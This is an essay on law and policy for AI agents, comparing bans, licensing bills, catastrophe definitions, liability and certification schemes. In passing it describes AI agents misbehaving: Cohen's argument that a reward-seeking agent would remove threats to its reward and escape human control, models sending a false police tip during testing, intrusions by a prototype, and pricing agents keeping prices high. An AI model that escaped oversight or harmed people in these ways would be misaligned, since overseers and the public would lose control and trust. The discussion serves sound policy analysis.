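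Cohen admits that the ban would catch some harmless systems and doesn't expect anyone to draw a tight boundary soon. He would relax the ban once researchers could tell which agents would decline a chance to escape. Until then, a developer would have no way to earn permission, whereas under Osogami's scheme it could build a record one step at a time.

A ban prevents unforeseen hazards more completely than any standard, because an agent that doesn't exist can't cause harm. But this ban targets one broad danger, the loss of human control, so it would leave the bakery's agent on the market, along with almost every other agent that could have an ordinary accident.

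### Approval and intervention in Congress

American lawmakers have mostly preferred powers to inspect and block models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

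| Proposal | Who is behind it | What sets it apart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they can release an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Least prescriptive; no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies; power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft; most measures would take 18 months to start |

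Under the MONITOR Act, a model's release would trigger its examination, so an official wouldn't need to identify a specific accident first. This is useful for unforeseen hazards, but the examination comes late. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage in July, so an approval process for releases would not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have had a better chance, because someone from outside the company might have taken the alert of 27 June more seriously than the staff who let the test continue.

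The power to limit how fast capabilities grow has something in common with Osogami's rule. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its surprises are more likely to be small, and people can learn from them before the next model arrives. Nobody has to know in advance what the surprises will be. However, regulators would need a measure of capability, and abilities can improve unevenly. A model that is barely better than the last on average might still be much better at hacking.

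Some of this is already happening without a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Stricter bills have made little progress. In mid-September Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence and Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI kill switch. Neither proposal had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A kill switch is attractive when nobody knows what might go wrong, because it works whatever the cause, but it only helps if somebody notices the problem in time. The baker could have switched off her agent at any moment, but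 she had no reason to until the tenant was in hospital.

### Lists of catastrophes

A regulator must decide what counts as dangerous before it can block a model on that ground. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's draft bill uses similar figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

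California's definition sets a size threshold, but it also requires that the risk be foreseeable and that the incident happen in one of three ways. The model must help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

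Suppose an agent that manages drug supplies for a group of hospitals replaces one preservative with another, and 60 patients die of a reaction no doctor had seen before. The death toll exceeds the threshold, but the law's definition probably doesn't cover the accident, because the agent made no weapon, didn't escape anyone's control, and its choice of preservative was a mistake rather than a crime.

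Legislators could delete the list of named dangers and keep the numerical thresholds. A developer would then have to look for anything that might kill more than 50 people, which would be hard to do and hard to enforce. With the list, the developer at least knows what to test. A reasonable compromise would require specific tests for the listed dangers. It would also require open-ended searches and reports of strange behaviour, and include the power to stop a model for a reason that isn't on the list.

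*Algorithmic Black Swans*, by Noam Kolt, who also co-wrote the *Science* proposal, argues for this more general kind of preparation. A "black swan" is a rare, extreme event that people fail to anticipate. Kolt uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show how much harm can come from neglecting such events, and thinks that companies have too little incentive to prevent harm spread across a whole society. He sets out principles for what he calls "algorithmic preparedness". In public health, a country can stockpile masks and train doctors without knowing which virus will come next. For agents, the equivalent might be complete logs, tested off switches and emergency contacts at every large developer. These would reduce the damage from an unforeseen catastrophe, but they might not prevent it.

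### The case against precautionary rules

Opponents of such rules say first that people would lose benefits. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies unless someone can show that they are seriously harmful. In his view, designing policy around the worst cases prevents the best ones from happening. Suppose an agent that checks prescriptions could save 500 lives a year, and a regulator takes two years to approve it. A thousand people die because of the delay, but nobody can identify them, and their deaths are unlikely to come up at a congressional hearing. An official who approves a harmful agent, however, may lose her job. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious.

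In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, urges policymakers to accept trade-offs and to avoid "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You don't believe the promise, but if the reward is large enough, even a minute chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over the wallet. Regulators can make the same mistake. If each life is valued at $10 million, even a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction would appear to justify spending $80 million to eliminate that risk. People could then justify almost any rule by imagining a way for the world to end.

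This is a fair objection to rules that rest on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. It doesn't answer Cohen, who claims that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeking agent would be *likely* to remove threats to its reward. His opponents need to find a flaw in his argument, and he complains that many academics just call it speculation or say that other problems worry them more. California's SB 1047 was aimed at AI that caused mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars of damage, and Cohen said that investors who called such risks imaginary could have a lot to lose from the bill only if the risks were real. This is overstated, because a company with harmless models would still have paid for audits and lawyers. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

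The weight that lost benefits deserve depends largely on whether people can recover from a mistake. If a purchasing agent spoils some yeast, the supplier can claim compensation, the seller can fix the agent and everyone else can learn from it. Delaying every purchasing agent for years to prevent that would be foolish. But nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, or undo an escape by an agent that people could no longer shut down. Thierer's approach is therefore strongest for the ordinary accidents that make up nearly all the known examples, and Cohen's is strongest for a small class of agents whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

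A harder problem is that the official who issues a licence won't know about a hazard nobody has identified. Approval may then become a formality, or depend on how cautious the official is. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The coalition blames part of regulators' ignorance on the companies, which it accuses of not being fully open about incidents with unreleased models. It calls for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards.

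Audits can uncover what a company knows and hasn't told anyone, such as the warnings OpenAI had in May and June, but not hazards that nobody knows about. Limits on an agent's reach or on how many steps it can take unsupervised require less knowledge, and regulators can loosen them as evidence comes in. Osogami would also make developers produce that evidence, since they understand their agents best. He says this would slow the growth of autonomy, and that he intends it to.

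Thierer and others also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. Software is easy to copy, and a country that builds banned agents may gain an advantage over those that don't. Thierer warns that a worldwide ban would need intrusive surveillance and that rival governments would still cheat. Broughel looks for lessons in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States never ratified and Canada later left. Osogami admits that malicious users could evade his step limit, so he relies on penalties for firms that break the rules.

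Cohen would rely on controlling the hardware. Training the most advanced models takes a very large number of specialised chips, and governments can restrict the sale of those chips, sign treaties and check that other countries comply. This is more realistic than policing every copy of a program, but it becomes less effective if developers learn to train equally capable agents with fewer chips.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a much better outcome than Kyoto. Few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes to sell instead. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models as well, so the prospects of a ban may depend on whether they have something else to sell. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio and Cohen wrote with others, proposes one candidate, a highly capable "Scientist AI" that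 would explain the world and answer questions instead of acting as an agent. Cohen has also designed an agent that works in a sealed room and optimizes only for rewards it receives before the door opens. He concedes that this would be inconvenient for some uses. A baker who wanted it to order flour would have to go in, ask which supplier was cheapest, then come out and place the order herself.

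## Using liability and regulation together

A government can use safety rules and lawsuits together. American companies that produce hazardous waste, for example, must follow technical rules and also face claims for the damage it does. Economists have tried to work out when using both works better than using either alone. Their models assume that the firm or the regulator knows what the risk is, so the models need some adapting for hazards that nobody has identified.

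### What "optimal" means

Economists call a set of rules optimal if it leaves society with the lowest total cost. In the earlier examples, the total was spending on care plus expected harm. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, also considers the benefit of the activity and the cost of running the legal system. Putting these together, the best rules for a single service are the ones that maximise

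b − x − p(x)h − a

where b is what the service is worth to everybody, x is spending on care, p(x)h is expected harm, and a is the cost of lawyers, courts and inspectors. The best outcome usually includes some accidents. In the $10 million example it left a 1% chance of one, because another dollar of care would have prevented less than a dollar of harm. Useful innovation counts through b, so a rule that drives a good agent off the market is costly even if it prevents every accident.

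The formula leaves out who bears the loss. Shavell justifies this on the grounds that insurance compensates victims much more cheaply than lawsuits do. Several estimates put the cost of the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If liability didn't make anyone more careful, he concludes, it would be best to abolish it and let people insure themselves. That is a good reason not to use liability for a hazard that no precaution or amount of searching could have prevented. But the tenant above the bakery might still ask why her own health insurance should pay for harm caused by somebody else's purchasing agent.

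Nobody can calculate the optimum for an unforeseen hazard, because its probability p and harm h are unknown. But we can still ask which rules give someone a reason to look for the hazard, and which limit the damage if nobody finds it.

### Four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each approach costs to administer. He thought these factors broadly justified the existing practice of leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and heavily regulating many hazards to health and the environment.

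Firms understand their own activities better than officials do, which usually favours liability over regulation. With AI agents, firms have less of an advantage. A developer knows its own model, but a regulator that collects incident reports from the whole industry may have the best idea of how often purchasing agents do harm.

Regulation and liability both work less well against a hazard nobody has thought of. An official who hasn't thought of descaler leaking next to bleach can't write a rule about it, and a seller who hasn't thought of it can't compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. Strict liability works best here, because a court only needs to observe the harm after it happens. Under negligence, the court must also decide how much care was right, and Shavell notes that some decisions, such as those about research, are hard to include in that standard. Looking for unknown hazards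 is a kind of research. A judge can check whether an agent had a spending cap, but would struggle to decide whether its developer had spent enough on looking for unknown hazards.

The next two factors favour regulation when the seller is a start-up with $2 million or when nobody can trace the harm, but not for every agent. Liability relies on what victims know. The yeast maker knew at once that its yeast had spoiled, but shoppers may never find out that they paid a little too much because pricing algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Regulators therefore have a better reason to inspect pricing agents than to inspect purchasing agents.

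Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation because it costs money only when somebody is harmed. Shavell (2012) shows this for negligence, and argues that courts should therefore examine a firm's behaviour in more detail than inspectors do. Suppose there are a million purchasing agents, and one in a thousand does $50,000 of damage each year. Compensation would be $50 million, and the legal system might cost another $50 million. Inspecting every agent for $200 would cost $200 million. But regulation is cheaper when agents share software, because a regulator can test each version instead of each agent. If all the agents came from 20 sellers, each of which released four versions a year, the regulator could test every version at $500,000 each, for $40 million in total.

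Liability also works badly for very small harms. Shavell points out that nobody sues when a lawsuit costs more than the loss, even if the threat of one would have prevented the harm cheaply. The person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class would spend more on a lawsuit than the place was worth. A rule against agents changing other people's bookings would help more than a right to compensation.

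### When firms differ

In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it must set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lenient for the most dangerous. Firms know their own risk, but liability alone makes them take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. The standard sets a minimum level of care, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability.

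Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that this result depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If victims sue only half the time, courts could double the damages, and firms that can afford to pay would take the right amount of care. Schmitz shows that once courts correct damages this way, combining liability and regulation never helps if all firms are equally wealthy. Regulation alone is best if they are poor enough, and liability alone is best otherwise. The combination can be better when wealth varies and enough firms are poor.

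The earlier example illustrates this. Suppose that half of the firms selling agents have $2 million and the rest can pay for any harm. In each group, half sell agents that could do $4 million of harm and half sell agents that could do $16 million. The regulator knows that the average potential harm is $10 million but cannot tell the firms apart. The formula for the chance of an accident is the same as before. The table gives the expected cost to society per firm under strict liability.

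| Firm | Liability alone | Standard of $230,000 alone | Standard of $208,000 and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, could do $4 million of harm | $269,000 | $270,000 | $258,000 |
| Poor, could do $16 million of harm | $869,000 | $390,000 | $408,000 |
| Rich, could do $4 million of harm | $239,000 | $270,000 | $258,000 |
| Rich, could do $16 million of harm | $377,000 | $390,000 | $377,000 |
| Average | $439,000 | $330,000 | $325,000 |

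Most of the improvement comes from the standard, which makes the poor firms spend far more on care than the $69,000 they would otherwise choose. Liability also helps because it leads the rich firm with the most dangerous agent to spend $277,000, more than the $208,000 the standard requires. The regulator can therefore relax the standard a little for everyone else.

A gain of $5,000 per firm is small, and Schmitz acknowledges that a regulator who could treat rich and poor firms differently wouldn't need the combination at all. Such a regulator would apply the standard to poor firms and leave rich ones to the courts, though Schmitz thinks people might object that this violates equal protection. A simple way to avoid the objection for companies is to let every seller choose between meeting the standard and insuring itself in full.

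Schmitz's correction also requires courts to know how often injurers escape liability, so that they can multiply damages by the right amount. Nobody yet knows this for AI agents, and until somebody does, Shavell's original reason for using both liability and regulation still applies.

Liability is worth much more when the regulator has missed something. Suppose every agent could do $10 million of harm, but the regulator has heard only of accidents that do $2.5 million and sets a spending standard of $92,000. A rich seller then studies its own agent and discovers the full $10 million risk. If it faces only the standard, it has no financial reason to spend more, and the expected cost to society is $492,000. If it is also liable, it raises its spending to $230,000 and the expected cost falls to $330,000, a saving of about $160,000 from one firm.

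Shavell also extends the model to cases where the regulator knows something that firms don't. Only the firm can observe the part of the harm that depends on its own circumstances, and only the regulator can observe the part that is common to all firms. If firms underestimate the common part, a standard can correct their mistake. Incident reports could give a regulator this kind of knowledge about a widely used AI system. The extended model doesn't cover a hazard that appears in neither the firm's records nor the regulator's.

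### Breaking the rules and following them

If a seller has to obey a standard and can also be sued, courts need to know how compliance affects liability. Kovac holds that breaking the standard should establish liability, and that meeting it should be no defence.

Much of the law already combines liability and regulation. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) reports that most American courts treat breaking a safety statute without an excuse as negligence in itself. Obeying the statute may help convince a jury that a firm was careful, but the firm can still lose if a reasonable person would have done more. Most European countries have similar rules. In France and Belgium a breach automatically counts as fault, while in Germany and Portugal fault is presumed but the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

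The usual explanation is that judges should respect decisions by elected bodies. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci object that this doesn't explain why judges may demand more than those bodies did. Their own explanation is about firms that can't pay full damages. Under negligence, the firm with $2 million has two reasonable options. It can spend the full $230,000 on care and owe nothing, or spend $69,000 and accept an average of $100,000 in damages. The second option is cheaper. But if a regulator makes the firm spend at least $205,000, falling short of full care no longer saves it any money, so it spends the remaining $25,000 and avoids liability. A regulatory standard somewhat below the ideal can therefore produce ideal care, as long as courts require ideal care.

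This works only if a careless firm has to pay for every accident. If courts excuse it from paying for accidents that would have happened even with due care, the firm will spend only $205,000. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci find that the effect is more robust when care makes accidents smaller as well as rarer. They add that regulating only the precautions that limit the size of the harm may be enough.

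Limiting the size of the worst accident suits AI agents well. If a mandatory limit on what an agent can buy or control reduced the harm from the worst accident from $10 million to $2 million, a firm with $2 million could pay for it in full. Strict liability would then give the firm the right incentive for every other precaution. The regulator would have to know how to limit the damage, but not what might cause it.

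One half of Kovac's rule is less useful than the other for hazards that nobody foresaw. American courts treat a breach as negligence only if the standard was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A seller who ignored a rule about peanuts would be liable to a customer with an allergy, but not automatically to a tenant who breathed chlorine. If no standard mentions a hazard, no breach will automatically count as negligence when the hazard causes harm.

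Compliance with regulation should not be a complete defence against liability. Suppose the seller of the bakery's AI agent had followed every rule on allergens, payments and record-keeping, none of which mentioned storing acid next to bleach. If compliance were a complete defence, the tenant would lose the case because the regulator hadn't foreseen the accident either. Sellers would also have no reason to look for hazards the rules didn't cover, and might prefer not to find any, since a discovery could lead to a new rule.

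Kovac's rule adds little where the developer is strictly liable, as he also proposes, because courts would then not consider how careful the developer was. It matters mainly for users, and for developers in places that keep a negligence standard. Shavell opposed treating a breach as automatic negligence. His model suggests one possible objection, that a uniform standard is too strict for the safest firms.

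### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a firm from liability if it has met certain requirements. The best argument for one is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model firms that may be safe or unsafe. Extra precautions help only the unsafe firms, but after an accident a court may confuse the two types.

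Suppose an agent that checks prescriptions is worth $500,000 a year to society, and its seller keeps $30,000 of that. Each year it has a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm. No further precaution would reduce that chance, so a perfect court would never find the seller negligent. If real courts wrongly find negligence in four cases out of ten, the seller expects to pay $40,000 a year and withdraws the agent. Society avoids $100,000 of expected harm a year but loses a service worth $500,000. A regulator who could recognise the agent as safe in advance, and protect its seller from such claims, would prevent that loss.

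Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that complying with regulation should end a firm's liability when its activity is valuable enough to society, and should only reduce the damages when the activity is less valuable. Their argument assumes that the government can't subsidise useful firms, and it leaves out firms that can't pay damages. In the United States, the Supreme Court has ruled that approval by the Food and Drug Administration can block lawsuits over medical devices but not over drugs, a distinction based more on the statutes than on economics.

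Protecting approved products from liability does harm only when officials approve an unsafe one by mistake. They will approve some unsafe agents, because they can't test for a hazard they haven't thought of. It would be better to limit the protection to the hazards they tested for. A seller whose agent passed a thorough test on allergens could be immune from claims about peanuts but would still be liable for harm from chlorine.

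### Scherer's certificates

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes another way to combine liability and regulation. A new agency would certify AI systems. Manufacturers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would be strictly liable. The legislature would set the goals because it is elected, the agency would write the detailed rules because it could hire specialists, and courts would decide who was responsible after an accident.

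Scherer saw problems with regulating AI both before and after an accident. Before one, officials may not notice a project that needs little physical equipment, involves people in many places and uses parts that nobody designed to work together. Even if they find it, they may not recognise its dangers. After an accident, regulation may come too late, especially if the harm is catastrophic. He still thought regulation feasible, partly because large companies were taking over AI development. That argument is stronger now, since a handful of companies with enormous data centres train the most advanced models.

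Suppose certification requires $230,000 of care, and certified firms are then liable only for negligence. This makes certification worth paying for without banning uncertified agents, so a firm can still deploy an unusual agent that no official knows how to assess. The drawback is that firms with little to lose won't want a certificate.

| Firm | Expected cost without a certificate | Expected cost with a certificate |
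|---|---|---|
| Can pay for the full $10 million of harm | $330,000 | $230,000 plus the fee |
| Has $2 million | $169,000 | $230,000 plus the fee |

The rich firm applies if the fee is less than $100,000. The poor firm stays uncertified and takes as little care as before, because under strict liability it can't lose more than it owns. The agency would therefore spend its time on firms that would have been careful anyway. Compulsory insurance would fix this. If the firm with $2 million had to insure itself for the whole harm, and its insurer could observe its care, operating without a certificate would cost it $330,000 too.

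The tenant would have a weaker claim against a certified agent than against an uncertified one, even if the agency had never considered the danger that injured her. Limiting the certificate's protection to claims about hazards the agency examined would avoid this, but the certificate would then be worth less to its holder, so fewer firms would apply.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, prefers existing liability law to new rules. The four factors give this position some support, because a large developer can pay for most accidents and understands its models better than any official. The July intrusions fit the argument fairly well, since OpenAI is rich and Hugging Face knew whom to blame. But the argument doesn't apply to start-ups with few assets, harms too small or too hard to trace for anyone to sue, or catastrophes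 that no company could pay for.

The administration's reliance on existing law is also a difficulty. Legal experts, including Gabriel Weil, doubt that current American law covers agents that act on their own, partly because the main hacking statute requires proof of intent. One can share Bessent's belief in lawsuits and still think they will work only if Congress first changes the law, as several bills now in Congress would.

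The administration hasn't relied on lawsuits alone. Stanciuc reports that on 9 October the administration's SI Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing. The SI Force warned that late reports and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". A duty to report is safety regulation even if no new statute creates it, as are the audits the SI Force has ordered.

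### Whether it all comes down to regulation

Kovac makes the opposite mistake when he concludes that controlling hazardous activities comes down to designing efficient safety regulation in advance. He also recommends strict liability for developers, vicarious liability for principals and a rule that compliance with regulation is no defence. If regulation were enough, that last rule would be unnecessary, because a firm that met an efficient standard would already have taken every precaution worth taking.

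In Shavell's model, regulation alone is best only when firms are so poor, or so unlikely to be sued, that liability would never lead any of them to do more than the standard requires. That may be true of some start-ups, but not of the largest AI developers. Liability is also most needed alongside regulation for unforeseen hazards, because regulators can't write them into the standard. Both points support Kovac's practical advice more than his conclusion.

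On a more generous reading, he also supports regulation in a broad sense, since he favors minimum assets, compulsory insurance and registration, which all apply before any harm occurs. Their main purpose, however, is to ensure that a victim can find someone to sue and that the defendant can pay. A regulator can impose them without knowing what the agent will do, leaving a court to deal with any accident once the facts are known.
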